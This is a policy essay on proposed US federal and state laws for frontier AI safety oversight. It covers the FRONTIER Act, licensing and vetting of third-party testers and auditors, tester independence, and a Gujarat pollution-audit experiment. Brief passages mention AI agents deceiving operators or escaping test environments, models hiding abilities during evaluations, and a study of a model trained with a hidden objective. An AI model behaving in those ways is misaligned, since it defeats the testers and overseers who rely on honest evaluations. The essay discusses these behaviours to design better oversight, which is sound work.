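Warner asked the Senate on 29 September 2026 to pass a new bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers would give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. S. 2938 has no such waiting period before release.

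Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, which ended the attempt. He thought the bill would give the board and the department too much authority and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges", which could mean courts or private assessors. He also wanted any federal standard to address state laws. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market flotations in history could be trusted to put safety before their share price.

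Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the same committee, published a six-point framework on 7 October. Like the 2023 framework, it is not a bill. Under it, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, with closer review for systems that show dangerous capabilities or could improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls. Government and private testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards.

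Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide on how government and private testers might share the work. National security experts in government might test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon. A private tester might be better placed to study whether AI agents deceive their operators or break out of a test environment. Of these proposals, Cantwell's gives the clearest reason for using both kinds of tester, but it is also the least finished because she left the penalties for later negotiations.

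### How the body would divide the work

A body that carried out the 2023 framework could borrow from all of these designs. A large company starting to train a new model would register with the body and state how much computing it expects to use. The body would tell the company which tests the law requires. Approved private testers would run most of them, and government staff would run the classified ones. Another private firm would audit whether the company followed its own safety framework. The results would go to the body, which would decide whether the conditions for release are met and put a public version of the results in the database. It could order new tests if the company changes the model or an incident casts doubt on the old results.

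The body would keep the work that needs public authority: writing standards, approving testers, receiving incident reports, demanding documents, deciding on licences and starting enforcement. Private testers would do the work that needs many specialists and a lot of time, such as running evaluations, inspecting records and interviewing staff. The body would also need to repeat a sample of the private tests, because it would otherwise have no independent way to judge the testers' work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, but a verifier would carry it out.

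Congress would still have to add several things that none of the proposals fully provides. The law would need a rule that connects test results to permission to release a model, since neither S. 2938 nor the registration system in the FRONTIER Act has one. It would need a deadline for testers, so that a slow office could not delay a release indefinitely and a hasty company could not release a model before the result. It would also need steady funding and a public database with a common format. If Congress still wants to cover facial recognition and other high-risk uses, it will need a separate test for them, because such systems can do harm with a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations.

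### Capture and political control

The conflict-of-interest rules in the 2023 framework would offer some protection against capture through money and job offers. They would do little to prevent capture that arises because officials meet company experts every week and depend on them for nearly everything they know, which is one reason to give the regulator some testers of its own.

Recent events suggest that White House control is at least as pressing a danger. Cruz's complaint about concentrated authority has some merit here, even for people who disagree with him about regulation, because a president would have much to gain from controlling a board that can set binding standards for every frontier developer. A board with fixed terms and members from both parties would be harder to pressure than a single official appointed by the secretary.

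The FRONTIER Act offers a partial remedy by dividing oversight among several bodies. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident and assessment reports and could sue developers that broke the rules, even if the federal department responsible did not act. The US Attorney General could still take over by suing over the same violations, which would put the state's case on hold. Each year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report on how independent the verifiers were from the AI industry.

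### Do the rules favour the biggest companies?

Licensing can protect companies that already hold licences. A firm with thousands of employees can afford a compliance department, while a small rival may give up or sell itself to the larger one. This objection was awkward for the 2023 framework from the start, because Altman was one of the best-known advocates of licensing and his company would have been among the first licence holders.

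Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that its tiers deal with this problem. In a statement, the Office of Congressman Obernolte argues that tying coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development leaves smaller innovators free to build new technology. This argument works for most start-ups, which will never train a model above the computing threshold. Even a small company that did so would mainly have to submit reports. But the exemption reduces safety, as the example of the laboratory with large spending and few sales shows. A fairer design might set the required tests by how dangerous a model is and charge the company for them according to its size.

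Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Their objections differ, and industry's opposition does not refute the worry that the plan would favour incumbents, since a rule can annoy large companies and still hurt their smaller rivals more.

### Can the government find the experts?

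The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the checking to private firms, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, partly because governments struggle to hire specialists. But before licensing a verifier, the under secretary's staff would still have to find that "every element" of its plan for assessing developers was adequate, from its benchmarks to its method of keeping up with new technology. They would struggle to judge such a plan if they could not design one themselves. The act provides for panels of outside experts to advise on licences, though many of the best-qualified people will have worked for a developer or a verifier.

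S. 2938 instead puts the work in the Department of Energy, where the government already has scientists. Its weapons experts would be useful for tests about nuclear weapons, but their knowledge of warheads would not help much in deciding whether a model has hidden its abilities during a test. The June draft's special pay and hiring rules would have helped either department, but neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act contains them. This is probably the easiest of the four objections to deal with, because Congress can fix much of it with money and a hiring clause.

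### Overriding state law

Preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law, has caused the most trouble in Congress. Developers dislike having to satisfy different rules in different states. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it would replace differing state rules with uniform standards. Many safety advocates reply that states have acted while Congress has not, and that a weak federal law could be worse than none if it cancelled stronger state laws.

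Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the June plan did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan's office told the Washington Examiner that the draft would override a new California law that requires AI companies to disclose summaries of their training data.

The July version would preempt state law on fewer subjects. States could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. They could still apply general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases. Nat Purser, policy director of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date. In the statement, carried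 by Capitol Releases, Purser cited the narrower preemption and the auditing provisions.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also saw improvement but objected to the timing. Its president, Brad Carson, says in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the override would start immediately, while the market for private verifiers would take years to set up. The act's deadlines support his point. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. Even if that licence were issued the same day as the rules, about 18 months could pass before a developer had to hire anyone, and the first report might take another six months. Ordinary compliance audits would begin sooner, about a year after enactment.

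Carson also notes that the override has no end date, whereas the June draft's would have lasted three years, and that its loose drafting could let it reach state laws protecting patients and consumers. Lawyers could also argue over whether the word "new" in the preemption clause spares obligations that states had already imposed. Congress could answer much of the criticism by keeping state laws in force until the federal system was working, and by letting the override lapse if the government failed to license enough verifiers. Carson's other objection is harder to meet with a small amendment, because it concerns who decides whether to release a risky model. Developers would make the initial decision by weighing the model's benefits against its dangers, and the Secretary of Commerce could step in only with an emergency order.

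### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Senate sent S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee in September 2025, and the bill was still waiting for a vote a year later. In their September 2026 letter, Hawley and Blumenthal cited recent cases in which swarms of AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems. Hawley repeated the argument for mandatory testing before release in a newspaper article two weeks later. Solender points out that most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the two senators will need support beyond their own bipartisan partnership.

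The FRONTIER Act has fared little better. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. House Speaker Mike Johnson then signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. After meeting AI executives at the White House on 29 September, Johnson promised only that lawmakers would keep assessing the matter.

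Talks on a separate Senate bill ran into trouble at the same time. Cruz said he was still working on catastrophic risks with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Cantwell, who would be in line to chair the Commerce Committee if Democrats won a majority, was not part of the talks.

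The elections have changed the prospects more than any of the bills did. Before the vote, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, privately urged his party's leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won back the House. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but does not expect them to end the patchwork of state laws.

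## Deciding who vets the testers

A law that requires outside testing has to define who counts as a tester. Otherwise, a developer could hire a firm that does not know how to test a frontier model, one that depends on the developer for most of its income, or an honest and capable group that cannot stop foreign spies from stealing what it learns. Somebody therefore has to check each tester's competence, independence and security, and somebody must be able to withdraw approval later.

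Lawmakers and governments have considered five ways to vet testers. The government can license them, a recognised body can accredit those that meet a published standard, or a profession can certify its own members. The developer can also choose a tester that meets criteria in the statute, or the regulator can choose the tester. The FRONTIER Act mixes these approaches, with licensed verifiers for the very largest developers and compliance auditors that large developers choose themselves.

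### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensed private verifiers goes back to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They called it "regulatory markets" and published a first version in 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI, and a fuller one, *Regulatory Markets*, in 2023. They argued that governments lack the speed and expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies left to regulate themselves are not accountable to anyone.

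Under their scheme the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators whose methods it expects to produce that result. Each company must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one, so the regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government keeps checking the results and revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

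Competition could also produce laxer methods, because a company choosing between two regulators will be tempted by the one that requires less. Hadfield and Clark relied on government oversight to prevent this, so officials must be able to tell whether a regulator is achieving the result. They can count car accidents, but they cannot count catastrophes caused by frontier models in the same way, and these will hopefully always be too rare to calculate a rate.

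Fathom (2026), a group that backs the idea under the name "independent verification organisations", has helped bring it to state legislatures. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of one such bill, lists Fathom as the bill's source. In Virginia, a committee version of the Virginia Senate's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) followed Hadfield and Clark closely. For each risk it wanted to cover, an applicant would have proposed its own definition of an acceptable level, a measurable way of checking it, and target figures. Verification would have been voluntary for developers.

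Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act shares some phrases with the Virginia bill and several of the same grounds for revoking a licence. But it would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, and it sets the acceptable level of risk itself, requiring a developer to reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This definition makes vetting harder because a verifier would have to estimate both the chance of a disaster and the value of the model, and nobody has a recognised qualification in that. A team that is excellent at testing whether a model helps with nerve agents has no special ability to judge whether its medical uses are worth the danger.

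### Getting a licence

Section 3(c) of the FRONTIER Act tells the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security what to put in the licensing rules. Each applicant would submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use to assess a developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and risk controls;
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them;
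- how it would keep its methods up to date as models and companies change;
- any subcontractors it wants to use;
- the technical qualifications of the people who would do the work.

The under secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk control. Read strictly, the second finding would disqualify every applicant, because no method of testing can ensure that. Officials would therefore probably accept the best plan that current methods allow. They should write that standard into the rules, because otherwise a rejected applicant could reasonably ask why its competitors passed.

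The independence finding raises a similar problem. Verifiers would have to report their funding and revenue and audit their own staff and leadership for ties to the industry. The sponsors want verifiers to be independent of the industry as a whole, a higher standard than independence from one client. But developers would hire the verifiers, so nearly every verifier would depend on the industry for income, and the under secretary would have to decide how much dependence to allow.

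Neither required finding concerns the applicant's own security. Verifiers would be entitled to see unredacted records from the largest developers, and a small firm that works for three of them might be an easier target for a spy than any of the three. The under secretary would have to provide a secure way to submit reports, and developers could impose confidentiality rules on a verifier. Officials could also add a check of the applicant's computers and staff, because the list of required findings is open-ended, but Congress would do better to require that check.

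The expert panels that advise on granting and revoking licences would each cover particular catastrophic risks. A panel on biological weapons might include virologists who could spot a worthless test in an otherwise impressive plan. The sponsors set no conflict-of-interest rules for these experts. The Virginia Senate bill was stricter. Members of its advisory council could not work for a company that develops or deploys AI, or own a stake in a company that does a significant part of its business in AI. After leaving the council, they would have had to wait a year before joining an AI firm or a verifier.

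Virginia's senators also had a better answer for specialists. If an applicant's plan was adequate for only some risks, the state could license the applicant for those alone. Under the federal bill, every element of the plan has to pass, so a laboratory with expertise in pathogens but not cyberattacks could take part only as a subcontractor of a licensed verifier, which would remain responsible for the whole assessment. This route maintains standards because subcontractors would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, but it makes specialists dependent on whichever general firms get licences first.

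### Losing a licence

The under secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- the verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the verifier departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change compromises its independence from the industry;
- models it verified fail, or have failed, to reach acceptable levels of risk control;
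- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has broken its other duties under the Act.

The fourth ground is the most unusual, because it makes a verifier answer for the models it assessed. A verifier could keep its licence if it showed that it had identified the failure in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the model fell short only because the developer had not made them. The Virginia bill had no such defence, and a verifier would have lost its licence if a model it had verified caused material harm of the type the verifier was supposed to prevent.

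The federal version has the advantage that officials could act on evidence that a verifier had passed a model with inadequate safeguards, without waiting for a disaster. But someone would have to find that evidence, most likely a second verifier whom the under secretary had asked to repeat the work. If nobody looks, a careless verifier could keep its licence for years, because catastrophes are rare even when safeguards are poor.

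The defence also gives verifiers a reason to list every conceivable weakness in each report, so that the list covers whatever goes wrong later. Long lists would make the serious findings harder to spot. The sponsors limit this somewhat by requiring that the recommended corrections be adequate, and the under secretary could limit it further by making verifiers rank their findings.

Verifiers would also have to improve their methods without breaking their promises. A firm that sticks to an old plan may lose its licence because its methods are obsolete. It could probably switch to something better safely, since only harmful departures from the plan count against it, but it would want to be sure before changing anything. The Virginia bill let a verifier adopt a new method and notify the state, which then had 180 days to ask questions or object. The under secretary could copy that procedure in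 the federal rules.

### What Virginia and California enacted

Virginia legislators cut their licensing plan down to a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible and what it would cost. The commission must consider licensing only if it recommends such a framework. Its report was due on 1 November 2026. The House version, HB 797, became law on 8 April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The Transparency Coalition campaigns for third-party audits, and its *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the commission's job as recommending legislation to license auditors, which goes further than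 the Act does.

If the commission does recommend licences, it also has to assess whether the Virginia Information Technologies Agency could issue them, as the original bill proposed. The agency may not be ready. Mirshahi (2026) reports in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* that a state watchdog found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing AI risks. An agency that has not worked out how to assess these risks for its own state will struggle to judge how a private firm assesses them.

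The first of two laws California passed in September 2026 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to write criteria for designating verification organisations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider their ability to assess risks, the expertise of their staff, how they handle conflicts of interest, and their independence from the company they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of lapses in cybersecurity, false statements, poor records and conflicts of interest. Developers don't have to use a designated organisation, so designation is mainly a way for testers to attract customers.

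The agency must consult working groups that include both engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The engineers will know what a test can realistically measure, but they will also help write the criteria for the testers who check their employers. The legislature did not specify the balance between engineers and safety experts.

Under the second law, nobody may sell or carry out certain AI audits in California from 2029 without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The companion law describes such audits as checks on the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor supplies information about itself, pays a fee and accepts rules of conduct. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the state attorney general.

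A register makes it possible to trace bad auditors and stop them from working again, but it does much less to keep them out in the first place. Legislators also weakened the independence rules before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, and from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bans job negotiations only during the audit and otherwise relies on a general rule against interests that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement.

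### When the developer chooses

Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act would let every large developer choose its own compliance auditor. The auditor would check whether the developer has followed its published safety framework. It would need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor would not need a licence, and no official would have to approve it before it started work.

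Readers of the audit report would do most of the vetting afterwards. The report must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, explain the method, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The Attorney General could probably seek penalties against a developer that hired someone plainly unqualified. But the sponsors provide no way to bar a bad auditor from working for other developers. They also leave security to the developer, which may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take them off the premises.

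There is some logic in vetting these auditors less strictly, because checking whether a company kept a promise is easier than judging whether the promise was good enough. The difference in difficulty is smaller when the promise is technical. If a developer has promised to test its models with the best available methods, an auditor who knows only about record-keeping can confirm that a test took place but cannot judge its quality.

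Illinois has already enacted almost the same rules. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026), and the Daily Herald called its annual outside audits a first for any state. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must have these audits starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. Illinois auditors have a somewhat wider job than federal auditors would, because they check compliance with the state's legal requirements, including those for transparency reports, as well as with the company's own framework.

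The Illinois bill describes a competent auditor in the same terms as the federal bill and also requires no licence. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In finance, professional bodies and regulators have written such standards over many decades. None exist for the safety of frontier models, so for the first few years auditors and their clients will have a lot of freedom to decide what is generally accepted. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Their support does not make it weak, but companies have less to fear from an audit when they choose the auditor.

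The European Union also leaves the choice to developers. Its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. Evaluators must have significant expertise in the relevant risk, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect confidential material. These criteria cover security more directly than either American text does.

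The code lets a company skip outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company looked early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call that stayed open for 20 working days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain itself to the EU's AI Office. This exception is a sensible response to the shortage of testers, but the company decides who is qualified, so one that does not want outsiders could set a very high standard and reject everyone who applies.

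### Accreditors and professions

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to improve quality among firms that check AI systems: certifying individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start by certifying individuals.

Laboratories and inspection firms usually need accreditation. Britain's national accreditation service, UKAS, assesses whether an organisation can do a specific kind of checking competently, impartially and consistently. Accreditors also reassess the firms and can suspend or withdraw accreditation. Using an accreditor keeps ministers out of individual decisions, which could matter in the United States too, because the White House has so much control over federal departments.

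An accreditor needs a standard to check against, and the UK government found too few such standards for AI. UKAS was running a pilot for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work. A firm could be very good at checking compliance with that standard without knowing how to test whether a model can write malware.

Certifying a process, such as a particular bias audit, has the same problem and others. The roadmap cites security certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for computer products, which took six months to a year on average and cost so much that many firms did not seek it. A method of testing frontier models could be out of date before it was certified. The government also worried that certifying a process could imply a consensus on best practice that does not exist.

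That left the professional route, for which the government planned to bring together professional bodies and standards organisations. In their first year, they would work on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills an assurance worker needs, and a study of what information testers need from their customers. Certificates or a professional register would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. A similar body, the UK Cyber Security Council, already sets standards of competence for the cybersecurity profession.

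A profession can expel members who behave badly, which gives individuals a reason to resist a client or an employer who wants a gentler report. It can also meet a clear need for training. Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train their auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. But professional bodies take years to build, and the British one would begin with a voluntary code. Certifying auditors also doesn't vet the firm they work for, which may have a financial interest in the client or keep the client's files on an insecure server.

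California's AB 1405 relies partly on the existing regulation of accountants. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Accountants have long experience of handling evidence and dealing with clients who want a clean report, so the exemption from independence rules makes sense. But an accounting licence is not evidence that someone can test a frontier model, so exempting accountants from competence requirements would be a mistake.

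### When the regulator chooses

When a regulator appoints the tester, the developer can no longer shop around for a lenient one. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission this power. If a company's documents are not enough to establish whether a general-purpose model complies with the law, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to do the work. The experts must have relevant scientific or technical expertise and be independent of every company that provides AI.

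The FRONTIER Act comes close to this by letting the under secretary order extra assessments at any time. An order could be used to check an earlier finding, to see whether a developer had made the recommended corrections, or to respond to a serious incident or a major change in a model. It could go to the developer, which would have to obtain an assessment, or to a licensed verifier, which would have to write a report. The second option seems to let the under secretary pick the firm, though the text does not rule out choosing the verifier that did the original work. A verifier that has already declared a model acceptable is a poor choice to check its own finding, and Congress could add a sentence requiring a different firm.

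A regulator that appoints testers can pick firms that tell it what it wants to hear, or reward friends with contracts. An administration could also send its harshest tester to a developer it wanted to punish, or its most lenient to one it wanted to protect. Officials could reduce this risk by drawing names at random from a list of approved firms, but someone would first have to decide which firms to approve. Appointment therefore works best when combined with one of the other arrangements.

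### Recognising competence while the science is unsettled

All five arrangements depend on somebody being able to recognise a good tester. That is hard when nobody knows the right answer to the test. A correct report that a model cannot help make a biological weapon would look much the same as a mistaken one from a firm that put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, time or extra training.

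Certificates currently do not settle who is qualified to test AI systems. The UK government found the quality of existing AI assurance certificates hard to judge, and none came from an organisation that UKAS had accredited. Commercial tools do not guarantee good work either. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

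Business groups have used this uncertainty as a reason to wait. Citizen Portal reported that a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the auditor register "premature" because nobody had objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that it would lead to questionable audits and distrust. She had a point about the standards, but waiting may not produce them, because testers learn what works by testing, and few companies will pay for that until the law or their customers demand it. Some developers have already signed up to outside audits, and without imperfect vetting, those audits would probably go ahead with no vetting at all.

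A regulator could also test applicants directly. Accreditors often send laboratories identical samples whose contents the accreditors already know, then compare the answers. A regulator could do something similar with AI models. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes an experiment in which the researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access than the others, failed.

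An oversight body could test applicants by asking them to find faults planted in a few models, and change the models each year. Firms would learn to pass, and a firm that finds planted faults might still miss one that arises naturally. Officials would still learn more from the results than from a written plan or a list of degrees. The exam might also expose bad methods before a developer relied on them to release a model. None of the American laws and bills described here requires such an exam, but the under secretary could add one under the FRONTIER Act's power to set other licensing rules.

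Virginia's idea of licensing a firm for named risks would also help. Officials may know enough to approve a firm's tests for cyberattacks, where a tester can show that an attack works, but too little to approve anyone's tests for deception. They could license the firm for cyberattacks only and openly admit that they can't judge tests for deception. Under the federal bill, they would have to declare the whole plan adequate or reject it.

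### A market with very few firms

Strict vetting can leave only a handful of approved testers, and the most likely candidates have ties to the companies they would test. Both the federal bill and the Illinois law call for experts with experience in frontier safety. People get that experience mostly by working for a developer or for a testing group that developers have given access. A developer that refuses access to a researcher who criticizes it therefore makes it harder for that researcher to qualify as a tester later.

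The FRONTIER Act's timetable could make the shortage worse. Once the first suitable licence is issued, every very large developer would have one year to hire a verifier, even if no other firm has qualified. The first firm could then have a monopoly, and the under secretary would find it very hard to punish that firm, because revoking its licence would leave the country's largest developers unable to obey the law.

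The Transparency Coalition finds the history of accounting reassuring because auditors stake their reputations on their work, and Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But Andersen's collapse also left four big firms to audit most large companies, which made each one harder to do without. AI testing would start with fewer firms, so regulators' reluctance to lose one would set in much sooner.

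Section 7 of the Act would at least make the problem visible by having the Government Accountability Office report each year on the verifiers' independence, how many have licences, whether they can meet demand, and what keeps new firms out. The first report would be due a year after enactment, when the licensing rules might be only six months old, so there may be few verifiers to review. The office could recommend changes but could not make them. Congress could strengthen the review by delaying developers' duty until at least three unrelated firms have licences, though that would give developers a reason to want fewer than three licensed firms. A deadline after which government testers step in would remove that incentive.

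Officials could also increase the number of testers by licensing specialists for single risks, giving new firms provisional licences under supervision, and counting experience with openly available models as well as with those of the big developers. Accounting firms that know how to run an audit could work with university laboratories that have the technical knowledge. Each of these measures would admit less experienced testers, so the oversight body would have to repeat more of their work.

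### The five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who checks competence and independence | Who checks security | How a tester loses approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government licence | Officials, with advice from expert panels | Officials, if the rules require it; developers may add conditions | Officials revoke the licence | Officials cannot judge the methods, or license so few firms that they dare not revoke |
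| Accreditation | A recognised body, against a published standard | The same body, where the standard covers it | The body suspends or withdraws accreditation | Standards for frontier testing barely exist, so firms may qualify in something less relevant |
| Professional certification | A professional body, for individuals | Usually the employer or the client | The profession expels the member | The profession takes years to build and does not vet the firm |
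| Developer's choice under legal criteria | The developer; regulators can object afterwards | The developer | The developer stops hiring it; nobody else can remove it | The developer picks an easy tester or claims that nobody qualifies |
| Regulator's appointment | The regulator | The regulator, with government clearances where needed | The regulator stops appointing it | Officials choose for political reasons or reuse the firm whose work is in doubt |

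## Keeping testers independent of the companies they test

A tester that passes every check of its skills can still be too lenient with a client. The developer usually chooses the tester, pays it, decides whether to hire it again, and may later offer jobs to its staff. Even without a bribe, a team leader who knows that next year's contract depends on a manager at the developer may soften a sentence, accept a weak explanation, or leave out a test that would take another month.

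Developers also control access to their unreleased models and internal records. When Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote a post on the different kinds of outside risk assessment, one reader replied that assessors are in the same position as Enron's auditor, because reporting something serious could end the relationship that gives them access. Shlegeris agreed that this tension was concerning, but said Redwood mostly avoids it because it could survive without official relationships with developers. Few commercial testers could survive without them.

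### What an honest report can cost

An example with invented figures shows how strong the pressure can be. A tester earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years, for a total of $10 million. If an unfavorable report brings a 40% chance of losing all that work, reporting honestly would cost the tester $4 million on average.

Suppose a regulator has a 10% chance of catching a false report. The average cost of lying is then a tenth of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed $40 million to outweigh the $4 million. That is four times what the tester expects to earn from the client. If the chance of being caught rises to 20%, a penalty above $20 million is enough.

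The example treats the whole fee as profit. A tester that keeps only a quarter of its fees after paying staff would lose $1 million by being honest, and a penalty above $10 million would offset that. The example also ignores the conscience and professional pride that restrain many people, and the added pressure from hoping for a job at the developer.

Random assignment removes the $4 million cost. If an outside body assigns the testers, sets the fee, and does not let the developer dismiss them, a tester's future income no longer depends on what it reports. Even a small penalty is then enough to make lying unprofitable. But the tester could still collect the fee while doing very little, so somebody has to check its work.

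### The Gujarat experiment

Economists tried this approach on pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, in a two-year field experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes their experiment.

Gujarat's High Court had required highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors since 1996. The rules already included several of the safeguards that lawmakers now discuss for AI. The regulator certified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying about 24,000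 rupees (roughly $480) on average, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
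- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the plants that were under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the rechecks found that 59% of the sample were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied.

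The new rules made a false report of compliance about 80% less likely, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied when working under the new rules, so the scheme did not simply attract more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, where the rechecks found 14%.

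Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, in a survey about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) The cuts came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Owners probably cleaned up when an accurate report was likely to bring a serious punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

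The sample was too small for the researchers to test each rule separately. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so this evidence is weaker than the rest. They argue that the rules support each other. Rechecks would achieve little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. A higher fee without rechecks would give auditors more money to keep or to hand back to the plant. Random assignment with a fee below cost would still encourage auditors to skip measurements.

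Gujarat adopted only part of the package. 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the state began assigning auditors at random and setting their fees in January 2015. By 2019 it had not introduced on-site rechecks, and officials read through the audit reports instead. 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can influence the choice, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. Plants pay a fixed cost for the audit. The experiment does not show how well this version works without the rechecks.

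### From 473 plants to a few AI developers

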